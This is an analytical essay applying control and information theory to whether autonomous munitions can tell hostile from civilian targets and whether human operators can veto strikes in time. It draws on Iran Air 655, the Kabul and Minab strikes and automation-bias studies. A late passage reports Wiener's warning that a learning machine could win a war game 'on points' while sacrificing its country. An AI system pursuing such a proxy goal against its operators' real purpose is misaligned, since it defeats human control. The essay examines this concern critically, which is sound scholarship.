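A small model shows when hostile status is observable. The state of a vehicle on a road consists of its position p, in metres, and its status s, which is 1 if the vehicle is hostile and 0 if it is civilian. The status never changes. A camera measures only the position, so the output matrix is C = [1, 0].

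First suppose that the status has no effect on how the vehicle moves, and that every vehicle is parked. Both numbers stay the same from one second to the next, so A = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and CA = [1, 0]. The observability matrix is [[1, 0], [1, 0]], which has rank 1, but passing the rank test requires rank 2. A vehicle at 300 m gives a reading of 300 every second, whether it is a troop carrier or a bus.

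Now suppose hostile vehicles move forward 1 m each second while civilian ones stay parked. The next position is p + s, so A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and CA = [1, 1]. The observability matrix becomes [[1, 0], [1, 1]], which has rank 2. Subtracting its first row from its second gives [0, 1], which picks out the status, so the second reading minus the first is s. For example, readings of 300 and then 301 give s = 1, which means the vehicle is hostile.

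The second model uses the same camera as the first and adds only an assumption that hostile and civilian vehicles move differently. An engineer could now correctly calculate that hostile status is observable and certify it, but the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption. The calculation gives s = 1 for a bus creeping forward in a queue and s = 0 for a parked troop carrier. More readings don't help, because they go into the same mistaken model. To check the assumption, someone has to find out by other means which vehicles were hostile and then compare how the hostile and civilian vehicles moved. An enemy who learns of the rule can also make the assumption false by driving like civilians.

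In the first model, s doesn't really belong to the state as engineers define it, because it has no effect on where the vehicle goes. An engineer fitting a model to the position data would leave s out and still predict perfectly. The first model includes s only because someone thinks it matters who is in the vehicle.

The vehicle's status as civilian or hostile is uncontrollable in both models. Even if someone could push the vehicle along the road, so that B = [1; 0], AB would also be [1; 0] and the controllability matrix would have rank 1, because pushing the vehicle doesn't change its status. This is not a moral defect, and neither is the munition's inability to change how many children are near its aim point.

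Applying inputs to a linear system doesn't help an observer work out its state, because the observer can subtract their known effects from the measurements. But people are not linear systems, so a soldier at a checkpoint who can't tell who is in a car may learn something by shouting or shining a torch at it and watching how the driver reacts. This helps only if hostile and civilian drivers react differently.

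### How often an alarm is right

Most real sensors fall between these two models. Hostile and civilian vehicles produce different outputs on average, but the outputs overlap, so the seeker sometimes mistakes one for the other. How much one can learn from its alarm then depends on how common hostile vehicles are.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the munition's search area, of which 20 are hostile and 980 are civilian. The seeker raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the hostile vehicles (its sensitivity) and ignores 95 per cent of the civilian ones (its specificity). It therefore raises 19 true alarms and 49 false ones (5 per cent of 980). Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or 28 per cent, are correct.

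Even if both 95 per cent figures come from an excellent test, a commander who took them to mean that 95 alarms in 100 are right would expect three or four mistakes among the 68 alarms, when there would be 49. In an armoured battle, with 500 hostile vehicles among the 1,000, she would be correct, because the same seeker would raise 475 true alarms and 25 false ones. For 95 per cent of alarms to be right with only 20 hostile vehicles, the seeker could raise no more than one false alarm, so its error rate on civilian vehicles would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

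A second check can make alarms much more reliable if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 true alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 88 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be right. But if the false alarms are mostly tractors that look like armoured vehicles from above, and the second check is a person watching the same picture, she may well make the same mistakes.

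### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is the report of the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the airliner had stayed in its airway, climbed steadily after taking off from Bandar Abbas and transmitted a civilian identification code. Fogarty didn't have the flight recorder or the wreckage, and he was investigating his own navy, which he cleared of negligence.

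The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up one brief signal of a type that Iranian F-14s used, but Fogarty concluded that it hadn't come from the airliner. The operator's equipment was still set to receive signals from near the airport, which the Iranian military also used, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the signal.

In the last minute before the captain fired, another crew member kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the screen in front of him, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who told him. Three others supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it wasn't clear whether they had reached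 that conclusion independently. Medical officers whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit.

The airliner's height was observable, and Aegis had calculated it correctly, but the captain didn't know it. The rank test shows that some calculation leads from the outputs to the state. It doesn't show that anybody will read the result correctly or pass it on. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's data system. An engineer could fairly conclude that the crew needed better displays, which Crowe also recommended, or that they should have relied more on the machine. (Automation bias, in which people trust a machine too readily, is the opposite mistake.)

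Knowing the aircraft's height wouldn't have settled whether it was hostile. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might also fly in a civilian airway and transmit a civilian code. Aegis couldn't identify an aircraft's type, and Fogarty wrote that no country's navy could assess the intentions of a pilot in flight.

The crew tried to find out by sending repeated radio warnings, and they took the lack of an answer as a hostile sign. But Fogarty thought the pilot was probably busy with air traffic control and not listening to the emergency frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. The silence couldn't show whether the crew were dealing with an attacker who was ignoring them or an airline pilot who hadn't heard them.

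Before the crew decided the aircraft was an F-14, they labeled it "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way even without the F-14 identification. This policy would apply to airliners and fighters alike when nobody could tell them apart, and the base rate counted against it. According to the US Department of Defense, more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area, and the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been five months earlier. There had been over 20,000 commercial flights since then. The captain did have reasons to think an attack was much more likely than usual that morning, though the usual likelihood was very low. His ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, Iranian fighters had flown during a similar battle in April, and he had received warnings about that weekend.

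### The Kabul strike

The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide, but in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces watched a car for about eight hours before they destroyed it. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, described what followed at a press briefing, transcribed in US Central Command's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

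US forces had more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats, and several warned of a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of the strike, a white Corolla arrived at a compound linked to ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State. As many as six drones were watching. The strike team saw men carrying bags and loading the car with what they took to be explosives. In the late afternoon, when the car had stopped about 3 km from the airport, the team fired a missile at it, killing three men and seven children. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* identifies the driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, as an aid worker.

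McKenzie explained that the team had selected the car "based on its movement" at a place they were already watching. This is the second model again, in which hostile vehicles can be identified by how they move. The drones recorded the car's stops accurately, but the team misinterpreted them, and watching for longer gave them more to misinterpret. The 60 reports of threats did not amount to 60 checks on this car. Even if the reports had proved that one hostile white Corolla was somewhere in Kabul, nearly all the others would still have been harmless.

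The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the conclusions of Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, who interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). A large fireball after the strike seemed to support the team's view because they thought it came from explosives in the car, but analysts later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

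According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said's team reviewed the same data that the strike team had. The reviewers also had much more time and knew how the day had ended, so it's hard to say how much the strike team should have worked out. It may have been impossible to tell from the air whether the car was hostile, but at least one child was briefly visible. The strike team reported only two men at the scene, but a later review of the footage found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) records that Said told reporters one of the errors was not noticing a child just before the strike.

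### Being right by luck

The crew of the Vincennes and the team behind the Kabul strike both believed something false. A soldier can also have a true belief about a target that isn't knowledge. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a building she may lawfully attack. A data feed that is usually reliable warns her that civilians are walking past. An enemy has taken over the feed and invented these civilians to stop her from firing, but by coincidence real civilians are there. Her belief is true, and she has good reason to trust the feed. But she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty, so by Nozick's third condition for knowledge she doesn't know that civilians are there.

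In engineering terms, the soldier's C matrix has changed without her noticing, and what she sees no longer depends on who is in the street. If she holds her fire, the civilians survive, which would count as a success in a log of outcomes. But the next false feed might show her an empty street when a family is there.

Devitt also describes the opposite problem, in which a soldier has enough evidence that someone is a civilian but doesn't believe this, for example because she distrusts the channel it came through. She may then look for more evidence, which is harmless if she has time, or wrongly decide that the person is an enemy.

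In Devitt's example, a drone normally identifies a target using its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own camera and software, it may have to withdraw. This is a sensible precaution, and a test team could easily check that the munition withdraws when they jam its radio. It is harder to make the munition withdraw when the enemy has replaced a source instead of cutting it off, because the outputs may look normal.

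### Surrender, wounds and changes of use

In the vehicle model, s never changes, but in war a target's status often does. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to transport soldiers. After the bus returns to purely civilian use, it is attacked because of its earlier role. It may have been a lawful target while the soldiers were using it, but by the time of the strike it is protected again, even though it may look the same from above.

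A tank crew's status can change even faster. If the crew decide to surrender, the tank looks the same from above until somebody opens a hatch. The laws of war partly address this by protecting soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and a camera can at least record that expression. But the crew need to know that something is watching them and which signals it can recognise. If the munition's seeker responds only to vehicles and the operator's screen shows only an outline, neither will register a white flag.

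Wounds are harder to recognize, because a wounded soldier may be unable to signal. In a thermal image, a man lying still beside a vehicle might be badly hurt, asleep or aiming a rifle. A munition 300 m up can't examine him as a medic could. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers.

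A site's use can also change while its database entry stays the same. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American attack destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays reporting by CNN, describes 2016 satellite images that show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate school entrance. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, adds that an American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019. But the note went into a separate system, and the main targeting database still listed the school as a military facility.

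CNN's sources also claimed that some target records carried warnings that they were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Most of this comes from unnamed officials. In mid-October 2026 the Pentagon still hadn't released its own report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. If the accounts are right, the school was easy to observe from space and somebody had observed it, but the people who approved the strike relied on an estimate of its status that was years old.

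### Choosing targets and places

A weapon doesn't need to observe a vehicle's status if someone has established it beforehand. Suppose the commander moves the munition's search area to a place where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are hostile. The same seeker now raises 855 true alarms and 5 false ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms are right. If every vehicle there is hostile, it can't raise an alarm on a civilian vehicle. The alarms are more accurate because the commander used what she already knew about the place, not because an engineer improved the munition.

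Restricting the types of target also helps. The ICRC wants a rule that limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a bus carrying soldiers, a tank doesn't become a civilian object when its passengers get out. Earlier versions of the UN expert group's text included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it. The ICRC claims only that such a rule would significantly reduce the risk.

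Another approach is to make civilians behave in a way that shows they are civilians. After the loss of Flight 655, Fogarty recommended that the United States tell Iran that it would presume aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran to be harmless only above 25,000 feet. A plane's height would then have indicated its status, because pilots would have known the rule. According to his endorsement in the US Department of Defense report, General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, rejected the message to Iran but let stand a recommendation that airlines climb to that height before crossing.

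Such a rule puts much of the burden on the people it is meant to protect. Flight 655 was assigned a height of only 14,000 feet, on a route 123 nautical miles long. A pilot who hadn't heard of the rule would have looked hostile, and an attacker could have obeyed it by flying above 25,000 feet, then dived later. Fogarty exempted small aircraft that couldn't fly so high, but wanted them to announce their intentions by radio. A pilot whose radio was broken would again have been silent.

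The munition's commander also has to find out whether an area is free of civilians before she relies on it being so. She is in a better position than the operator, since she may have hours or days and can ask people on the ground, but the strikes in Kabul and Minab show that long observation and old records can both mislead. Civilians can also enter the area after launch. A car travelling at 50 km/h crosses the 5 km box in 6 minutes, so a family that was far from it at launch could drive through well before the 30-minute search ends. The army could prevent this by closing the roads, if it controls them.

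Restricting the target type has gaps too. An armoured ambulance may look much like a troop carrier, and a rule that allows attacks on tanks doesn't protect a crew trying to surrender. The enemy can also respond by moving tanks into a village. The restrictions work best against something like a warship far from any shipping lane, where there are few civilian ships to mistake for it and none can arrive quickly. A commander who applied them strictly could seldom launch the munition in a town.

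## Whether a person can intervene in time

An operator who recognises an ambulance can save the people in it only if her abort takes effect before the munition hits. Controllability doesn't guarantee this, because it means only that some input would work in some finite time, which may be longer than the time left before impact.

### Errors that nobody can correct

Feedback usually reduces a small error after it has occurred. The thermostat turns on the heater after the room has cooled a little, and the munition's autopilot corrects for a gust after the gust has pushed it off its line. Killing the wrong people is an error that no later input can reduce. Suppose an engineer adds a variable to the munition's state that is 1 while the people in the vehicle are alive and 0 once the munition has killed them. Some inputs change this variable from 1 to 0, but none changes it from 0 to 1, so the enlarged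 system isn't controllable in Kalman's sense, which requires that inputs can take the system from any state to any other.

Feedback after a strike can therefore improve only later strikes. To control the current strike, the operator has to predict what the munition will hit and act before there is any harm to measure. She will sometimes predict wrongly and abort a dive at a real troop carrier. She can often correct that mistake by sending another munition, which is a good reason to abort when in doubt. But if the carrier's crew kill some of her own side in the meantime, those deaths are irreversible too.

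### Controlled invariant sets

Engineers formalize the idea that an abort is still possible with controlled invariant sets. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some admissible input keeps the system in the set at the next step. Such an input then exists at every later step too, so the system never has to leave. Unlike controllability, this doesn't require that the system be able to reach every state.

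To find the largest such set, an engineer starts with all the acceptable states and deletes those from which every input leads outside the set. This may leave other states with no input that keeps the system inside, so she repeats this step until there is nothing more to delete.

The acceptable states are those in which the munition hasn't hit the vehicle. Suppose it needs 1.5 seconds to turn away, and time runs in half-second steps. With 0.5 seconds of the dive left, a munition still heading for the vehicle will hit it whatever the fins do, so the engineer deletes that state. She also deletes the state with 1 second left, because that is still too late to turn. With 1.5 seconds left, the munition can still turn away, so she stops deleting. The remaining set contains the states in which the munition is searching, has turned away in time, or is diving with at least 1.5 seconds left.

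The 1.5-second figure depends on what counts as a miss. The fins can accelerate the munition sideways at 5 m/s², so in 1.5 seconds they can move it about 5.6 m (½ × 5 × 1.5²). That is enough to miss the vehicle, but not to protect children standing next to it unless the abort also disarms the warhead. If the warhead cannot be disarmed and the munition has to land 15 m away, the fins need nearly 2.5 seconds.

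The autopilot can wait until the edge of this set before it turns, but the operator has to act much earlier because the picture she sees is out of date and her command takes time to arrive. An engineer can account for these delays by including pictures and commands in transit as part of the state. The set of states from which the operator can prevent a hit is then much smaller. If an enemy might jam the link at any moment, and the munition keeps diving when it receives no signal, that smaller set contains no diving states.

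### The eight-second dive

The munition's abort delays in the table below are invented. In the second column, two munitions start diving at the same moment and the operator deals with them one after the other.

| Step | One dive | Second of two dives |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 1 s | 1 s |
| She deals with the first dive | – | 4 s |
| She notices the problem and decides | 4 s | 4 s |
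| Her command reaches the munition | 1 s | 1 s |
| The munition turns away | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| **Total** | **7.5 s** | **11.5 s** |

If one munition dives, the operator can intervene with half a second to spare. If two dive, she would need 11.5 seconds to intervene on the second but has only 8, so it hits the vehicle and kills the people inside whatever she decides. She may still be responsible for her decision about the second munition, since guidance control doesn't require that she could have changed the outcome.

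Even the single abort works only if the operator can see the red cross from the start of the dive. If a tree hides it for the first second, her abort comes half a second too late, although the autopilot could have turned away at any time in the next 5.5 seconds. Her abort also comes too late if the munition has to land 15 m away.

The operator's time also varies from dive to dive. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. She fails whenever she takes more than 4.5 seconds, or in about 31 dives out of 100. For her to be in time in 99 dives out of 100, the dive would have to last nearly 10 seconds. A test report that gave only her average time would make the abort look much more reliable than it is.

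### What one bit can do

The operator's power is also limited by how few options she has. Once the munition is diving, she can only abort or let it continue. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns limits of this kind. Suppose gusts can push a munition onto any of nine parallel lines, 1 m apart, and a crude autopilot has only three responses: shift 3 m to the left, do nothing, or shift 3 m to the right. It can bring the munition from the outer lines to the middle three, but it can't narrow the outcomes further. In general, with D possible disturbances and R possible responses, at least D/R different outcomes remain, which here is 9/3 = 3.

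In this form the law assumes that the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. A shift to the left fits this assumption because it takes each of the nine lines to a different place, but an abort doesn't. Whether the vehicle is an ambulance, a school bus or a tractor, the munition flies away and the people inside live, so the operator doesn't need a different response for each. She does need more than two responses if some situations call for something other than aborting the strike or letting it go ahead. When children are standing beside a troop carrier, for example, it may be best to wait a minute until they have gone, and a veto doesn't let her do that.

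The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit on feedback. They measure uncertainty about a system's state X by its entropy in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit, and a state that is known for certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits by which knowing the controller's state C reduces uncertainty about X. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is

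ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is the amount by which a feedback controller can reduce the system's entropy in one action. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction a controller could achieve without observing the system. Each bit that a controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty. The proof adds an imaginary environment to keep the total entropy constant. Any extra reduction from feedback must then come from the correlation that measurement has created between the system and the controller.

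In the paper's simplest example, the system is either 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely and the controller doesn't measure the state first, flipping leaves the result as uncertain as before. If it measures first and flips only the 1s, the result is always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describes a controller as a pair of communication channels, one bringing information from the system and the other acting on it. For the munition's operator, the first channel is the video, which can carry millions of bits a second, and the second is the abort link. A choice between two options carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and less when one option is rare. If 2 dives in every 100 are at the wrong vehicle and the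 operator aborts exactly those two, her veto carries about 0.14 bits per dive.

Such a veto can save everyone in an ambulance, even though it conveys only one bit. The number of bits measures how finely a message distinguishes between possibilities, not how much depends on it. Nobody thinks a jury's verdict trivial because it conveys only one bit, guilty or not guilty, perhaps after weeks of evidence.

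An operator's veto may carry no information about the target. An operator who always aborts or never aborts sends 0 bits. One who aborts half the dives by tossing a coin sends one bit per dive, but that bit has nothing to do with who is in the vehicle. If, in tests, an operator aborts dives at ambulances no more often than dives at troop carriers, her presence doesn't protect ambulances in particular, however conscientious she feels.

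Conversely, having information does not guarantee good control. Touchette and Lloyd point out that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not enough. The outcome is as predictable for a munition that reliably hits ambulances as for one that reliably spares them. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions. Such a function could count a dead child as far worse than a missed tank, but someone would first have to decide how much worse.

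### The Patriot shootdowns

The calculations so far assume that the operator aborts whenever she should. Accidents involving the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, give some reason to doubt this. In two separate accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in total.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. But they describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because established army practice favoured the automated settings. The army expected its operators to leave those settings alone, and a veto is much weaker under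 those conditions, even if the button works perfectly.

Automation bias can lead someone to follow a machine's bad advice (a commission error) or to do nothing because the machine hasn't warned her (an omission error). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the shooting down of Flight 655 as an example of aversion, and says that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner. The official inquiry supports this account only in part, because Aegis couldn't identify an aircraft's type.

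### Experiments on advice from machines

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from features such as the shape of the tail whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, the participants did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

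People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change depended on how much people knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overrate it. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

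Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated good changes from bad ones. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

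The cadets and the other group each failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although this may partly reflect confidence in their first answers rather than distrust of the machine.

Military training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets volunteered, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. They also knew more about AI and had done better during practice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

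The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, which it often would be in real life, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions. Certifying the munition's seeker might likewise make operators defer to the seeker more, including when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies.

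*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it was fallible, but it in fact disagreed half the time, whether or not they were right.

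When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 online participants in the second did so in 67.3 per cent. When it agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. In the cases where it disagreed, the students' accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Decisions about firing the missile changed about as often as the identifications did.

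Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no detectable difference, and a more humanlike manner had only a small effect. People were somewhat more reluctant to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a machine's advice may be less likely to persuade people to kill than to hold fire.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. They did not choose participants for military experience, and participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right. The task was also deliberately hard. People who gave in to the robot had been about 50 per cent confident in their first answer, compared with about 66 per cent for people who resisted it.

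The ability to check probably explains some of the difference from the aircraft experiments. Participants with a guide to wing shapes could see that the advice was wrong, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's advice. An operator with clear video may be closer to the first group, while one who sees only an outline and a confidence score is closer to the second.

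What people say about machine advice can also give a different impression from how they act on it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, found that people often questioned whether a robot had any moral understanding, and none of those advised by the robot wrote of following it blindly. But few people who defer to a machine are likely to say that they do, and Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did after a robot disagreed with them.

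None of these experiments involved aborting a weapon in flight. They measured mainly errors of commission, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't detect errors of omission. The munition's operator is more at risk of errors of omission, because the dive continues unless she acts. The closest comparison may be George and colleagues' driving simulator study, in which drivers also had to act to prevent a collision. They reacted sooner if they were already sharing the steering.

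### Giving the operator more time

Defenders of human supervision can reply that this is an argument against badly designed weapons. The operator fails in the two-dive case because two munitions are allowed to dive at once. If the second dive starts at least 3.5 seconds after the first, she can abort both in time. The UN expert group's draft limits on duration and the number of engagements would help for the same reason.

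The army could also slow each attack down, for example by making the munition circle for 20 seconds after it finds a target, while the operator watches the video. Counting the dive, she would then have 24.5 seconds to notice and decide, enough for six targets at 4 seconds each. But during the delay a vehicle may drive under some trees, or its crew may fire first, so an army that is losing soldiers to that vehicle will want a shorter delay.

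Changing what happens when the operator does nothing takes less time. The munition could turn away unless it receives her approval at least 1.5 seconds before impact. In the two-dive case, she can still approve the first attack, and the second munition turns away because she hasn't got to it. The army loses a target, but nobody dies in an attack she had no time to check. Jamming the link would also make the munition turn away, and an enemy could exploit this. The rule works only if she thinks before approving each dive, rather than pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

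Better screens could shorten her decisions. If each took 2 seconds, she could handle two simultaneous dives in 7.5 seconds. A sharper picture of the red cross helps her judge for herself, but a large label reading "armoured vehicle, 97%" may save time because she accepts it without doing so. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals, but they didn't test them on decisions to kill. For the munition, the operator would have to identify the vehicle herself before the seeker's label appeared, which would take some of the time the better screen was meant to save.

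An experiment could show which of these changes work. It would need trained operators on shifts of realistic length, with the real delays in the video and radio link. The researchers would randomly vary how many munitions dive at once, how long the operators have to respond, what happens if they do nothing, and whether they see the seeker's label first. Wrong targets would have to be about as rare as in the field, because an operator who expects an ambulance every few minutes watches more carefully than one who hasn't seen one for a month. This rarity would make the experiment expensive, because if 2 dives in 100 are at the wrong vehicle, the researchers need 5,000 simulated dives to observe 100 chances to abort a mistaken one.

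Testers would count how many attacks on wrong targets operators aborted in time, and how many attacks on right targets they aborted by mistake. Both counts are necessary because an operator who aborts every attack would get a perfect score on the first. If operators with 30 seconds let the weapon hit as many ambulances as operators with 8 seconds did, lack of time wasn't the main problem, and the army should look at what is on the screen and what it has taught operators to expect from the seeker.

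## Whether human values can be given to a controller as a target

Giving an operator 30 seconds instead of 8 helps only if her goal and the munition's goal are right. Feedback can't supply the right goal. A thermostat set to 45°C by mistake holds a bedroom at 45°C as reliably as it would have held it at 20°C.

The same is true of the munition's autopilot. As before, let p and v be its sideways position and velocity relative to the line to its aim point. With the feedback rule u = −(p + 2v), one step takes (p, v) to (p + v, −p − v), and a second step takes that to (0, 0). Every error therefore disappears in two seconds, if we ignore the limits of the fins. The calculation doesn't depend on what is at the aim point. An engineer would call the loop stable and accurate whether the munition was diving at a troop carrier or a bus, because stability and accuracy here describe only the error. Checking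 whether the reference value is right is part of validation.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and therefore always stays under their control. His evidence was a type of draughts program that IBM had developed. It used past games to adjust the weight it gave to features such as pieces gained or lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

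Wiener thought that armies would probably use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

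Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine isn't a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) held much the same view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

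Samuel was right about where a machine's purposes come from, which matters for deciding who is responsible. But this doesn't answer Wiener, since the man in the story also got exactly what he asked for. Similarly, the behavior of the seeker that learned to detect hot engines follows entirely from the pictures and learning rule its designers chose, yet none of them wanted it to attack a bus that had just stopped.

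### What a good regulator has to model

A theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seems to encourage the hope that a good enough controller would have to contain some representation of what people care about. The theorem appears in their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

In their setting, a system is in one of several states s, each with a fixed probability. A regulator gives a response r, possibly at random, and s and r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state:

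r = h(s)

If the regulator sometimes produced outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2 in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever was more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within a state. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. The function h, which gives the response for each state, is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

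That is a weak sense of "model". Suppose the states are "troop carrier", "ambulance" and "bus", and the outcomes are "somebody hit" and "nobody hit". A munition that always turns away produces "nobody hit" every time. The entropy of the outcome is zero, so the munition is optimal, yet h is a constant that contains no information about vehicles. John Wentworth makes this sort of criticism in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and argues for a stronger version, in which the regulator makes observations before it learns which task it will face, so it has to store whatever might matter to any of the possible tasks. Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the theorem doesn't extend easily beyond its original setting.

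Even the stronger version concerns a model of what the regulator acts on, which for the munition means vehicles and the people near them. It doesn't require a model of why ambulances matter.

A munition meant to follow human values would also need to represent who is in and around the vehicle, whether they have surrendered, what destroying the vehicle would achieve, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. It would need a rule for which combinations of these facts justify a strike, and a way to learn when that rule changes, as it does when a ceasefire begins. Engineers can work on representing the facts, some of which may be unobservable, but someone else has to supply the rule.

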